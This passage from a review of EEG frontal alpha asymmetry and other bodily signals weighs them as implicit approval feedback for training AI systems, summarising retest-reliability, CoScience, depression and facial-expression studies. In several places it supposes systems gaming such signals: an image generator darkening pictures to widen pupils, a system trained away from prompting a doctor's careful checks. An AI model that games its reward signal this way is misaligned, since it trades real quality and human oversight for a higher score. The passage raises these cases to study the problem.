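Several smaller studies had longer gaps between measurements. Winegust, Mathewson and Schmidt (2014), in *Test–retest reliability of frontal alpha electroencephalogram (EEG) and electrocardiogram (ECG) measures*, tested ten adolescents a month apart. Allen, Urry and colleagues (2004), in *The stability of resting frontal electroencephalographic asymmetry in depression*, followed women with major depression for up to 16 weeks. Vuga and colleagues (2006), in *Long-term stability of frontal electroencephalographic asymmetry in adults*, retested 99 adults, about half of them with a history of depression, after one to three years. Zsigo, Greimel and colleagues (2025), in *Frontal alpha asymmetry in major depression and comorbid anxiety disorder*, had the longest follow-up, testing 38 young people as adolescents and again about five years later. The table also includes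 a study by Christian Gold and colleagues, using figures from Lopez and colleagues.

| Study | People | Time between recordings | Frontal asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winegust and colleagues | 10 adolescents | 1 month | correlation 0.57 |
| Allen, Urry and colleagues | 26 women with depression | 8 weeks | ICC 0.61 |
| the same study | 15 women with depression | 16 weeks | ICC 0.56 |
| Gold and colleagues | 79 adults with depression | 3 months | ICC 0.61 |
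| Vuga and colleagues | 99 adults | 1.2 years on average | ICC 0.54 (frontomedial), 0.60 (frontolateral) |
| Zsigo and colleagues | 19 healthy young people | 5 years | ICC 0.04 |
| the same study | 19 with past depression and anxiety | 5 years | ICC 0.44 |

The coefficients hardly fall as the gap between measurements grows, up to about a year. An early study by Richard Davidson and colleagues, cited by Metzen and colleagues, found correlations of 0.53 to 0.66 over three weeks. Metzen and colleagues' own figures for F3/F4 are no better after two hours. The samples and methods differ, so small changes could go unnoticed. But much of the change in a person's score seems to happen within hours, and what remains after that seems to last for months.

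Lopez and colleagues list Metzen and colleagues' study with 541 people, a gap of 56.7 days and an ICC of 0.56 for frontal asymmetry. The published article has 370 people and describes its ICCs as same-day values. The two test days were about 57 days apart on average, so the listed ICC may come from another version of the analysis. The 0.56 value would fit the other studies, but the published same-day ICCs are not evidence that frontal asymmetry is stable over two months.

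Healthy young people's ranking by frontal asymmetry changed almost completely over five years. Zsigo and colleagues connect this instability with a rise in the group's average asymmetry, from 0.004 to 0.107, which might reflect the brain maturing. But a rise that everyone shared would explain very little of the instability. For two measurements, the ICC after removing any shared change is (F − 1) ÷ (F + 1), where F is the ratio of the variation between people to the variation left over. Their F of 1.09 gives an ICC of about 0.04, the same as before the shared change was removed.

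With 19 people in each group, the estimates are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.38 to 0.46 for the healthy group and from −0.02 to 0.74 for the other, so a true value of about 0.45 would fit both. It is also unclear how much the result applies to adults, whose brains change more slowly. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *State sensitivity and five-year longitudinal stability of resting-state EEG biomarker candidates*, followed 208 healthy adults for about five years and found an ICC of 0.84 for alpha power at the back of the head. They did not calculate frontal asymmetry, but their recordings included frontal electrodes and are publicly available, so another researcher could calculate its stability without testing anyone.

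The nearest substitute is measurements from the back of the head. *Temporal stability of posterior EEG alpha over twelve years* reports a correlation of 0.85 for adults' overall alpha and 0.57 for the difference between right and left. The difference is again less stable than overall alpha, but it remains partly stable for more than a decade.

### The lasting part and the part that changes

In *Does Resting Electroencephalograph Asymmetry Reflect a Trait?*, Hagemann, Naumann and colleagues (2002) pointed out that researchers were treating resting asymmetry as a pure trait even though its retest correlations were modest. Using latent state-trait theory, they estimated that 60% of the variance is lasting and 40% momentary. These shares add up to 100%, so they presumably leave out random error.

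The split fits the retest figures fairly well. If a recording has an internal consistency of 0.90, then 10% of the variance is error and 60% of the remaining 90% is lasting, so the retest correlation should be 0.54. Vuga and colleagues found that value at the frontomedial electrodes. A resting score would then be 54% lasting, 36% specific to the occasion and 10% error.

The 36% is the interesting part for feedback because it could include changes in a person's feelings. It could also include the effect of a cap sitting a centimetre further to one side than last time. Cap position is unlikely to explain the changes within Metzen and colleagues' test days, because the cap probably stayed on between recordings. Tiredness or boredom after two hours of tests seems more likely.

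Little evidence so far suggests that the part of asymmetry that changes between measurements follows how people feel. Vuga and colleagues found that changes in depressive symptoms were unrelated to how stable a person's asymmetry was. If asymmetry rose and fell with mood, the people whose symptoms changed most should have had the least stable scores. This evidence is only indirect, because depressive symptoms develop over weeks, while a reaction to an AI system's output lasts seconds.

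### How much recording a score needs

Internal consistency, the 0.90 in this calculation, is agreement within one recording. Frontal asymmetry does much better on it than on retest stability. Allen, Urry and colleagues found good internal consistency but only modest stability in the same women. More recently, *Neurophysiological Correlates of Neuroanatomical Dimensions in Major Depressive Disorder* reports an ICC of at least 0.85 between the odd-numbered and even-numbered pieces of a recording. A low mood or a badly attached electrode that lasts through the recording raises this kind of agreement, even if neither is present the next day.

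Researchers long treated eight minutes as the standard recording length. To estimate reliability, they had cut recordings into one-minute blocks and treated each block like a question in a questionnaire. As Towers and Allen explain, the usual reliability coefficient rises with the number of questions, so the estimate depended partly on how finely researchers divided the recording. Even a two-minute recording could look acceptable if they divided it into eight 15-second blocks.

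Towers and Allen took resting EEG from about 100 students and worked with the two-second pieces from which the asymmetry score is calculated. They picked between 20 and 400 pieces at random from each student's recording, split them at random into two halves, and calculated an asymmetry score from each half. They then correlated the two scores across students and corrected for each half containing only half the data. They repeated this 1,000 times for each number of pieces they tried.

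This method gave a reliability of about 0.90 for 100 pieces, or roughly a minute of recording. For 40 pieces, or about 22 seconds, the reliability was about 0.70, according to *Prefrontal Asymmetry and Parent-Rated Temperament in Infants*. Both times hold only if every piece is usable, but Towers and Allen warn that blinks and muscle activity can spoil up to half of a recording.

The one-minute figure may also be optimistic, because Towers and Allen drew their pieces from throughout a longer recording. A hundred consecutive pieces repeat much of the same voltage, so they probably contain less information than a hundred scattered ones.

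Even a minute is long for a reaction to an AI system's output. Five overlapping pieces cover about four seconds, roughly the time it takes to read a short sentence and react to it. Extrapolating Towers and Allen's results to five pieces with the standard formula gives a reliability between 0.2 and 0.3. Averaging over many outputs could make the score more reliable, but the score would then measure the person's response to the whole set and wouldn't identify which output they disliked.

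### Responses to faces, one week apart

Nearly all of these figures come from people at rest. Koller-Schlaud, Querbach and colleagues (2020), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Frontal and Parietal Alpha Asymmetry*, came closer to the situation of someone reacting to an AI system. They showed emotional faces to 23 healthy adults, measured their asymmetry as they viewed the faces, and repeated the session about a week later. For evaluating asymmetry as feedback, this small study deserves more weight than the large one by Metzen and colleagues, who warn that their resting results are hard to apply to emotional tasks.

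Reliability was moderate to high at every pair of electrodes within a session, but between sessions it was only fair at the frontomedial electrodes and moderate at the frontolateral ones. The exact figures differ between published summaries. Metzen and colleagues give correlations of 0.30 to 0.45 for the weaker sites, which include the frontomedial pair, and 0.63 to 0.73 for the stronger ones, which include the frontolateral pair. Lopez and colleagues give intraclass correlations (ICCs) of 0.52 and 0.70. In both summaries, the response was less repeatable at the frontomedial electrodes, which researchers use most often.

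With 23 people, the difference between the two sites could be partly chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.73 for the correlation of 0.45, and from about 0.29 to 0.83 for the correlation of 0.63. Metzen and colleagues' much larger sample shows a difference in the same direction, but Mathewson and colleagues' sample of older adults does not. A developer would be wise to record both pairs.

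Low agreement from week to week isn't necessarily a fault in a feedback signal. Lopez and colleagues accept it for measures that researchers compare with something else in the same session, such as a player's strategy in a game, which may differ the next time. If people felt differently about the faces in the second week, their asymmetry should have changed too. Koller-Schlaud and colleagues checked this by excluding people whose ratings of their mood, or of their empathy with the faces, had shifted between sessions. Some reliability values rose, which suggests that part of the instability was a real change in how people responded, but the analysis was exploratory and had even fewer participants.

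A decoder can't distinguish a real change in a person from a change in the recording. If it was trained last week on someone's usual responses to good and bad outputs, it may misclassify that person's responses today. Because reliability is higher within sessions, it makes sense to recalibrate the decoder at the start of each one, but that requires some of the effort that implicit feedback was meant to save.

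Like the resting studies, this one compares people with each other, so even a perfect correlation between the two weeks would not show that the signal can distinguish one face from another. A test closer to feedback would show each person the same items on two days, score each item, and check whether the items that raised that person's asymmetry on the first day raised it again on the second.

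## What large studies find that frontal asymmetry indicates

Researchers first interpreted frontal alpha asymmetry as a sign of pleasant feeling, and later of approach motivation. Some now link the right side to self-control. Most of the evidence for these interpretations comes from studies of a few dozen people. When laboratories worked together or researchers reanalysed several datasets using the same method, the expected links mostly did not appear.

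### From pleasant feeling to approach

Richard Davidson's early work linked left frontal brain activity with pleasant emotions and right frontal activity with unpleasant ones. In a typical experiment, he and his colleagues showed people short films meant to amuse or disgust them and found relatively greater right frontal activity during disgust. If this account were right, a high asymmetry score would be a sign that the person likes what they are looking at, which is close to what a feedback system needs.

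*Prefrontal Brain Asymmetry* (Sutton and Davidson, 1997) measured resting asymmetry in 46 students on two occasions. The students also completed questionnaires about their usual feelings and about two motivational systems. The behavioural approach system (BAS) drives people to pursue rewards, and the behavioural inhibition system (BIS) makes them cautious when something might go wrong. Asymmetry accounted for more than 25% of the variance in the strength of students' BAS relative to their BIS, which corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.50. It did not correlate significantly with their usual levels of pleasant or unpleasant feeling.

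This result already counted against the pleasant-feeling account, but a sample of 46 gives imprecise estimates. The 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.50 runs from about 0.24 to 0.69. A study of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.20 with pleasant feeling about three times in four.

Anger helps separate pleasantness from approach because it is unpleasant but can motivate approach. In a 2001 experiment by the psychologist Eddie Harmon-Jones and a colleague, students wrote an essay and then read an insulting or neutral evaluation that they believed another student had written. The insulted students showed relatively greater left frontal activity, whereas the pleasant-feeling account predicts less. Those who showed more of it also reported more anger and behaved more aggressively.

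In 2003, Harmon-Jones and colleagues told students who were angry about a rise in tuition fees either that the decision was final or that they might still prevent it. Left frontal activity was greater in students who expected to be able to act, which suggests that it reflects the urge to act more than the anger itself. Both experiments were small compared with later studies.

Studies of sadness have given mixed results, as Kamińska, Magnuski and colleagues (2025) note in *The effect of high- and low-approach motivated sadness on frontal alpha asymmetry*. They propose that sadness can come with a strong or a weak urge to approach. A man who misses a dead friend may long to be near her, while someone in a hopeless mood may want nothing. The distinction is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a researcher can explain any change in asymmetry during sadness afterwards by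 assuming a strong or weak urge to approach. Kamińska and colleagues avoid this problem by inducing the two kinds of sadness separately and stating their prediction in advance.

### Right frontal activity and self-control

In the counterpart to the approach account, right frontal activity is supposed to increase when people want to get away from something. *Frontal Asymmetry as a Neural Correlate of Motivational Conflict* (Lacey and Gable, 2022) reports that attempts to show this have had mixed results. Some researchers now suspect that right frontal activity reflects motivational control, which includes holding back an impulse and settling a conflict between wanting something and fearing it.

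*Frontal asymmetry and motivational systems*, a thesis from the University of Alabama, describes a way to test whether right frontal activity reflects avoidance or control. One condition gives people something they only want to avoid, and another gives them something they both want and fear. Right frontal activity should rise most in the first condition if it reflects avoidance, and most in the second, where the two motives conflict, if it reflects control.

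The control account, if correct, would be a problem for using asymmetry in oversight. A doctor who is inclined to accept an AI system's treatment plan but stops to check a dose is restraining an impulse, so her right frontal activity should rise and her asymmetry score should fall. A system trained to raise the score would learn to avoid whatever made her stop and check, even if the plan was correct and a careful doctor should have checked the dose.

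### A test in ten laboratories

Much of this research comes from single laboratories that tested modest samples and each chose their own way to process the EEG. Ten German laboratories set out to fix both problems in a joint project called CoScience. *The Methodology and Dataset of the CoScience EEG-Personality Project* (Paul, Short and colleagues, 2022) describes the design, in which each laboratory planned to test 72 people with the same tasks and questionnaires. *Frontal Alpha Asymmetry as a Marker of Approach Motivation* (Paul, Beauducel and colleagues, 2024) reports the asymmetry results from 740 people.

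The study used three situations expected to produce different amounts of approach motivation. In the resting measurement, taken three times during the session, people sat for eight minutes and opened or closed their eyes every minute.

In the guessing task, people first saw whether they were playing for nothing, 10 cents or 50 cents. They then saw a number, usually 4 or 5, and guessed whether a hidden number was higher or lower. They won the stake if they guessed correctly and lost it otherwise. The computer had fixed the outcomes beforehand, so wins and losses were equally common whatever people guessed. If asymmetry reflects approach motivation at the moment of recording, it should be higher while people wait to play for 50 cents than for nothing.

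In the picture task, people saw photographs with a coloured frame and pressed a button to indicate the frame's colour. The photographs ranged from erotic images of couples, women and men to smiling or neutral people and trees. Each of the seven categories had eight pictures, each shown eight times, for a total of 448 presentations per person. Participants also rated how pleasant and how arousing they found each category.

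According to the capability model, traits show up in asymmetry only when a situation brings them out, which is a reason to question earlier null results. To address this objection, Paul and colleagues tested whether asymmetry changed with the situation, whether it was related to people's traits, and whether that relation was stronger in situations that invite approach. CoScience's online display of the analysis lists 24 effects, ten for situations alone and fourteen involving personality.

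#### How the forking path analysis works

To calculate an asymmetry score, researchers must decide how to filter the recording, remove blinks and treat extreme values, which electrodes to use as the reference, and which frequencies count as alpha. Each decision has several defensible options. A researcher who tries a few and publishes only the analysis that shows an effect can find one in pure noise, often without intending to mislead anyone.

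The CoScience researchers dealt with this by using what they call a cooperative forking path analysis. For every step, they listed all the options that earlier publications had used and that were feasible with their data. Preprocessing alone had 14 steps with 57 options in total, which combine into about 18 million complete procedures, or paths. The researchers voted on the path they considered best and preregistered it, which means they recorded the hypothesis and the analysis in advance. Their conclusion rests on this path. They planned to repeat each test afterwards on at least 1,000 other randomly selected paths.

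The result is a curve of effect sizes, sorted from lowest to highest, with the preferred path marked. If the preferred path gives a significant effect and nearly all the others don't, the effect probably depends on an arbitrary choice. If the preferred path gives no significant effect, the curve shows whether another reasonable choice would have changed the answer. All the paths use the same people and recordings, so an accident of sampling can appear in every path, and the share of significant paths isn't the probability that an effect is real.

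#### What the 740 people showed

Asymmetry did not reliably differ between tasks, and it was unrelated to the traits people reported. Paul and colleagues added Bayesian statistics, which can weigh evidence that an effect is absent as well as evidence that it is present. They conclude that their analysis could not support asymmetry as a marker of approach motivation, either as a state or as a trait.

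A null result is weak evidence if the study could easily have missed a real effect. With 740 people, a standard two-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.10, which would explain 1% of the variance. Sutton and Davidson had reported a correlation that explained more than 25%.

Measurement noise is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Sutton and Davidson averaged two sessions, which gives more reliable scores than a single session. If one session's retest reliability is 0.55 for asymmetry and 0.80 for the questionnaire, a correlation of 0.50 between two-session averages implies a correlation of about 0.42 between single-session scores. A study of 740 people would almost always detect a correlation of that size.

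A sample of this size also has an 80% chance of detecting a situation's effect on asymmetry if the average change is about 0.10 standard deviations of the individual changes. With an effect that small, and individual changes that followed a bell curve, about 54% of people would change in the expected direction and 46% in the opposite direction. An effect that CoScience could plausibly have missed would therefore be of very little use for reading one person's reactions.

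The participants were healthy, right-handed, heterosexual people aged 18 to 30, so the result may not apply to everyone, and none of them judged an AI system. But winning money and looking at attractive people are standard examples of approach motivation, and a marker that doesn't respond reliably to them is a poor candidate for detecting whether someone wants a chatbot to continue.

### Personality across 79 samples

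CoScience's null result for traits was unsurprising given an earlier meta-analysis. *Resting Frontal EEG Asymmetry and Personality Traits* (Kuper, Käckenmester and Wacker, 2019) combined 79 independent samples and grouped the traits into extraversion, neuroticism, impulsivity, anger and defensiveness. Paul and colleagues summarize it as finding no reliable association between these traits and frontal asymmetry. Anger is notable here because it had supplied the best argument for the approach account. But the meta-analysis covers people who are often angry, not people whom an experimenter has just insulted, so it doesn't directly contradict the 2001 experiment.

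Small samples may explain why individual studies found strong links that don't appear in the combined evidence. Paul and colleagues cite a median correlation of 0.19 in research on individual differences, and they see little reason to expect a higher one between questionnaires and brain recordings. If the true correlation were 0.19, a study of 46 people would detect it only about a quarter of the time. The observed correlation would have to be at least 0.29 to reach significance, so the significant results, which journals prefer to publish, would all overstate the true value by half or more.

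The null result is partly good news for a feedback system, because developers would not have to correct asymmetry scores for how extraverted or anxious a user is. However, more than half of the variation between people in resting scores appears to be lasting, and nobody has reliably shown what this lasting part reflects. Some of it may come from anatomy, such as a skull that is slightly thicker on one side.

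### Depression in five datasets

Depression should be easier to link to asymmetry than personality is. It commonly reduces both pleasure and drive, so the pleasant-feeling and approach accounts both predict lower asymmetry scores in depressed people. Researchers have reported this difference since 1983, and some have called asymmetry a biomarker of depression.

van der Vinne, Vollebregt and colleagues (2017), in *Frontal alpha asymmetry as a diagnostic marker in depression*, collected studies that compared patients and healthy people at the electrodes F3 and F4. Kołodziej and colleagues, in *No relationship between frontal alpha asymmetry and depressive disorders*, describe the conclusions of this meta-analysis and an earlier one as sceptical. They also criticise the methods of the studies that went into it. Of 17 studies, 12 reported only one or two pairs of electrodes, and only four showed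 a map of the effect over the scalp. Without a map, readers can't tell whether a difference at F3 and F4 comes from the frontal cortex or from a source further back whose signal spreads unevenly to the two sides.

Kołodziej and colleagues took resting recordings of 388 people from five independent studies and ran 270 analyses. They varied the electrodes, the reference, the statistical comparison and the controls for age, gender and education, and in some analyses they estimated where in the brain the signal came from. Only 13 of the 270 were significant. If there were no effect, 13 or 14 would be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, although the analyses overlap too much for an exact comparison.

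Four of the datasets can be used to compare people with diagnosed depression to healthy people. The values below are the differences between the two groups at F3/F4, in standard deviations, before controlling for age, gender or education. If the accounts of asymmetry are right, the values should be negative.

| Dataset | Depressed people | Healthy people | Average reference | Current source density |
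|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 29 | 22 | −0.57 | 0.04 |
| III | 27 | 21 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| IV | 22 | 72 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| V | 24 | 29 | 0.74 | 0.21 |

The average reference is the mean of all electrodes. Current source density estimates the current flowing at each site from the voltages around it, which reduces the influence of distant sources. Only two values are significant, a moderate effect supporting the theory in dataset I (−0.57) and a larger one against it in dataset V (0.74), so a researcher with just one of these datasets could have published a result in either direction, depending on which one they had. Weighting the four average-reference values by sample size gives about 0.13, against the theory, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.14 to 0.40.

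Differences between the groups in age, gender and education don't account for the conflict. After Kołodziej and colleagues controlled for them, the value for dataset I became −0.79 and the value for dataset V became 0.54, which was no longer significant. Each dataset is too small to rule out a moderate effect on its own. Together, they don't support using asymmetry to recognise depression, and they weaken the broader claim that the score shows how much pleasure or drive a person has.

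### Handedness and the experimenter

The side of the brain linked to approach motivation may depend on handedness. In 2012, Geoffrey Brookshire and Daniel Casasanto reported that stronger approach motivation went with greater left-sided activity in right-handers and greater right-sided activity in left-handers. If they are right, a system that applied the right-handers' pattern to everyone would interpret left-handers' asymmetry backwards. CoScience tested only right-handers, so a mixture of the two patterns can't explain its null result, but its findings don't cover left-handers.

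The experimenter may also affect the result. In *Dopamine-D2-Receptor Blockade Reverses the Association Between Trait Approach Motivation and Frontal Asymmetry*, Wacker and colleagues (2013) gave 181 men either a placebo or a drug that blocks some of the brain's dopamine receptors, and female experimenters recorded the men's EEG. In the placebo group, men with stronger trait approach motivation had greater left frontal activity, and the drug reversed this relation. But these effects were significant only in men whose experimenter was among those rated most attractive. They concluded that the link can be detected only when the situation arouses approach motivation.

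Finding a significant effect in only one subgroup does not show that the subgroups differ, particularly when dividing the sample makes each one small. In addition, a later experiment with 162 women produced nearly the opposite pattern. Impulsive women had relatively greater left frontal activity when the experimenter was a young woman (standardised coefficient 0.50, 105 participants), but this relation disappeared when the experimenter was a young man (0.04, 57 participants). The researchers, who had not asked about sexual orientation, suggest that embarrassment may have played a part, but explanations of this kind can fit almost any combination of results.

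The CoScience researchers preregistered this possibility. For this reason, they recruited only heterosexual participants and had them rate the experimenter's attractiveness at the end. Because everyone wore a mask during the pandemic, participants received a photograph of the experimenter before the visit. Someone using an AI system at home has no experimenter, but a partner may be in the room, or the system may speak in an appealing voice. If such things change asymmetry, a system could earn a higher score without giving a better answer.

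### Satisfaction after seeing a price

The pilot study by Limmeechokchai and colleagues is closer to how a feedback system would use asymmetry, because it compares one person's scores for different items. Participants rated each product from 1 to 9, saw its price for three seconds, and then rated it again, having been told to change their answer. The researchers recorded asymmetry at F3/F4 while the price was on the screen. Blinks, movements and other disturbances spoiled 24% of the original 1,260 trials from 21 people, and further exclusions left 820 trials from 19 people for the main analysis.

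The study's main test was whether asymmetry was higher for larger rating changes, and whether this relation differed between upward and downward changes. The difference was −0.051 per rating point (95% confidence interval −0.111 to 0.009), so the test was inconclusive. In an exploratory analysis, the difference was significant in the first of two 30-product blocks (−0.087) but not in the second (−0.013). Five other ways of calculating asymmetry, including the conventional formula and two other pairs of electrodes, did not reproduce the first-block result.

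Asymmetry was not clearly higher when people raised their rating than when they lowered it. The estimated change was −0.003 per point of increase in the rating, with an interval from −0.015 to 0.008. Even at the upper end of that interval, raising a rating by four points would add only about 0.03 to the asymmetry score, which had a standard deviation of 0.51 across trials.

Satisfaction with the product is probably a better stand-in for approval than a change made under instruction. Asymmetry was 0.018 higher for each additional point in the first rating, but this interval also includes zero (−0.001 to 0.036). Asymmetry fell by 0.089 between the first block and the second, which began after a five-minute rest. This drop is about as large as the estimated effect of liking a product five points more. It could be due to the products, which were different and mostly cheaper in the second block,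 or to tiredness or something else. Whatever the cause, a system that compared raw scores across the two blocks would have scored the second block lower overall.

In the most damaging check, Limmeechokchai and colleagues reran their main test on the last second before each price appeared, when nobody could have been reacting to it. They found the same pattern, and it was stronger than after the price (−0.108, with an interval from −0.168 to −0.048). Passing changes in a person's state, brain activity related to giving the ratings, or the number of comparisons could explain it. The researchers accept that they can't attribute the association to the price. An experiment that records only the period after an AI system's answer could not detect this kind of problem.

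The scores before and after the price were also almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06 across trials, so scores from such short recordings seem to be mostly noise or very rapid changes.

Finally, the researchers tried to predict from asymmetry alone whether a person had raised or lowered a rating. They trained a classifier on all participants but one and tested it on the one left out. It was right 54.0% of the time. Always guessing "raised" would have been right 54.3% of the time, because 445 of the 820 changes were upward. A fairer measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen upward trial gets a higher score than a randomly chosen downward one. The AUC was 0.538, with a 95% interval (0.476 to 0.564) that includes 0.5, the value expected from guessing. The classifier did no better when tested only on larger changes, which should have been easier to detect.

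If the balanced accuracy of 53.9% were real and the errors were random, the labels would shrink any difference between two outputs to about 8% of its true size. A learning system would then need roughly 160 times as many labels as it would with accurate ones.

The pilot is too small to be conclusive, and other consumer research is more favourable. Limmeechokchai and colleagues cite a systematic review in which frontal asymmetry was the frequency-based EEG measure most consistently associated with reported preferences. They also cite an experiment on how much people would pay for products, in which asymmetry in a much faster rhythm (25–40 Hz) predicted the answers but alpha asymmetry did not. Asymmetry may contain some information about preference, but alpha isn't necessarily the best frequency band for measuring it.

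### How defenders of the measure reply

The depression data give little support to the claim that the choice of reference explains null results. Researchers who defend asymmetry often make this claim because an average reference can let activity from other parts of the head into the frontal electrodes. Kołodziej and colleagues made 120 comparisons at single pairs of electrodes, half of them with current source density. Only four were significant, two in each direction, and all four used the average reference. Current source density, the supposedly cleaner method, removed these apparent effects and revealed no others. The CoScience researchers also varied the reference, the electrodes and the formula for asymmetry, among other choices.

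The evidence also counts against the objection that resting recordings are the wrong place to look, at least for the situations CoScience used. Paul and colleagues had described research on momentary states as more robust than research on resting traits, and they predicted stronger links with personality when more money was at stake, but the results from 740 people did not support that prediction.

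Some replies are harder to test because they give asymmetry a less direct role. *Frontal asymmetry as a mediator and moderator of emotion* continues an argument from 2004 that asymmetry may influence how strongly an event affects a person without tracking the emotion. *Differentiating reactivity and regulation* (2021) proposes that people's ability to detach themselves from failures masks the link between asymmetry and approach. Among 47 participants, those who detached more easily had relatively greater left-sided activity once the researchers controlled for the approach and inhibition systems. The idea remains open because CoScience's questionnaires did not include this trait, but it rests on a sample about the size of Sutton and Davidson's. Either account would also make asymmetry harder to use as feedback, because interpreting a score would require other information about the person.

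Averages over many people can also hide individual patterns like those Coan and colleagues found. If approach motivation raised asymmetry in half of the participants and lowered it in the other half, CoScience would have found no effect of the situation. Other researchers can request the CoScience recordings and test whether the same pictures raise a person's asymmetry in both halves of the trials. If they do, that would support personal decoders, but not the general rule that a higher score means more approach motivation.

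The strongest remaining reply is that laboratory emotions are too weak to shift frontal asymmetry. Winning 50 cents is a minor pleasure, and even erotic pictures lose some of their effect by the eighth showing. PsyPost's *Mobile EEG study finds positive emotions are more strongly processed in the left brain hemisphere* describes an attempt to study stronger emotions, in which researchers recorded 16 couples at home while they kissed, embraced and talked emotionally. Motion sensors helped separate brain activity from movement, though kissing also tenses muscles close to the frontal electrodes. Asymmetry may well respond to experiences of this strength, but most reactions to a chatbot's answer or a robot's choice of route are much milder, closer to seeing a price or winning a few cents.

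## Whether heart, skin, face and reward-related brain signals do better

Frontal alpha asymmetry is a poor sign of approval because large studies find no reliable link between it and either pleasure or approach motivation. Several other bodily signals respond much more clearly to emotional events, but most of them respond in a similar way whether the person welcomes the event or hates it.

### Heart rate, sweating and pupil size

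Two groups of nerves adjust the heart's rhythm. Sympathetic nerves speed it up, mainly to prepare the body for effort, and parasympathetic nerves slow it down. Parasympathetic activity changes as a person breathes in and out, so the time between beats varies even at rest. Researchers call the size of this variation heart rate variability.

*Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) links changes in the heart and circulation to the energy the body needs for what it is doing or about to do. A person's heart may therefore beat faster when they lean forward to type a reply to a chatbot, whether to thank it or to complain.

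Sympathetic nerves also make the palms sweat, which raises the skin's electrical conductance. Researchers measure either the overall level of conductance, which changes slowly, or brief rises called skin conductance responses, which start a second or more after an event. Pupils widen with arousal too, but also with mental effort and, far more, in dim light. An image generator rewarded for widening viewers' pupils could therefore increase its reward by making its pictures darker.

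*Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* classes heart rate and facial activity, but not skin conductance or pupil size, as signs of valence. The largest body of evidence on the question gives little support to the claim about heart rate. If heart rate did follow valence, a cheap wristband could supply part of what a feedback system needs.

### Bodily responses to five emotions

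Siegel and colleagues combined just over 200 laboratory studies covering 8,443 healthy adults. In each study, researchers tried to make people feel a particular emotion, using, for instance, films, imagined scenes or harassment during a task, and compared their bodily signals with a baseline recorded beforehand. Some studies also included a neutral condition, such as a dull film. The values below are average changes from baseline in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks those that differ significantly from zero.

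| | Heart rate | Heart rate variability | Skin conductance responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.52* | −0.18 | 0.45* |
| Fear | 0.49* | 0.45 | 0.61* |
| Disgust | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.48* |
| Sadness | 0.36* | −0.02 | 0.45* |
| Happiness | 0.33* | 0.19 | 0.50* |
| Neutral | 0.21 | −0.09 | 0.15 |

Skin conductance responses increased by about half a standard deviation in all five emotions. These responses can show that something has affected a person, but an increase is about as likely to come from anger as from happiness. The published values for anger and sadness are identical, including their confidence intervals, although there were 14 samples for anger and only 4 for sadness. One set of values may be a copying error, but the other three emotions show a similar increase.

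Heart rate rose only 0.12 more in happiness than in the neutral condition, and it rose more in anger than in happiness. Heart rate variability did not change significantly in any condition, but only four to nine samples per emotion included this measure, so a moderate change could have been missed.

The size of the heart rate response also differed greatly between studies. Siegel and colleagues estimate that real differences between studies, rather than sampling error, account for 65% of the variation in results for anger and 83% for fear. Who took part seems to matter, since in studies of fear, heart rate hardly changed among students but rose considerably among people from the wider community. Skin conductance responses were more consistent, with real differences between studies accounting for 16% of the variation for anger and 49% for fear.

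All of these averages may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish significant results. When Siegel and colleagues modelled a severe form of this bias, the average change across all bodily measures during happiness fell from 0.32 to 0.18.

Several signals together might distinguish emotions that no single signal can. Siegel and colleagues tested this by training a classifier on the patterns of change in 241 cases, each the average result for one emotion in one study. It identified the right condition, out of six, 31.5% of the time. A program that always answered "anger" would have been right 31.1% of the time, because 75 of the 241 cases were anger. Of the 39 cases of happiness, the classifier recognised 5 and labelled 11 as anger.

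This test has weaknesses. Most studies had recorded only a few of the signals, so an algorithm had to fill in more than half of the values. Averages over a whole study also hide patterns particular to one person, and Siegel and colleagues think a classifier trained on a single person's data might succeed. They didn't directly test whether bodily signals separate pleasant from unpleasant states, which is closer to what a feedback system needs, but the confusion of happiness with anger suggests that they may not do so reliably.

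### Facial muscles and visible expressions

Electrodes on the face usually record two muscles: the zygomaticus major, which pulls up the corners of the mouth, and the corrugator supercilii, which draws the eyebrows together. Siegel and colleagues left these muscles out of their analysis because researchers generally take them to reflect pleasantness rather than particular emotions. This makes facial muscle activity a more promising sign of approval for a feedback system than heart rate or sweating.

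But people move their faces for many other reasons. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence for the common belief that certain expressions reveal certain emotions, such as a smile for happiness and a scowl for anger. They asked how often the expected expression appears when a person feels the emotion (reliability) and how rarely it appears otherwise (specificity).

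A meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants found that people showed the expected facial expression in about 19% of emotional events, with rates for individual emotions between 15% and 25%. The intensity of the expression correlated at 0.32 with other measures of the emotion, such as people's own reports. Expressions therefore carry some information, but a system that treated the absence of a smile as displeasure would misread most happy people.

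Researchers know much less about specificity, because most studies don't report how often an expression appears without the emotion. Without that number, nobody can use Bayes' rule to work out how strongly a smile indicates happiness. Barrett and colleagues conclude that facial movements aren't reliable or specific enough to diagnose a person's emotional state, though they stress that these movements are not meaningless.

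Two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match illustrate both problems. The researchers looked for the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, and which many people regard as a sign of genuine happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners showed it in the first study and 25 of 119 in the second. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did. In the first study, all eight smiles occurred during a social interaction.

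Someone reading alone at a computer may be delighted with an answer but keep a straight face. The same person might smile at a chatbot that jokes and uses their name, even if its answers are worse. People can also produce a Duchenne smile deliberately when they aren't happy, and they often smile to show friendliness or submission. Facial recordings may therefore reflect the same politeness that developers hoped to avoid by not asking for ratings.

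Training data can make expression decoders look better than they are. People show the expected expression much more consistently when researchers ask them to pose an emotion than when they feel it. A decoder trained on posed photographs could score well on other posed photographs and still do badly with someone using an AI system.

### The case for distinct emotional signatures

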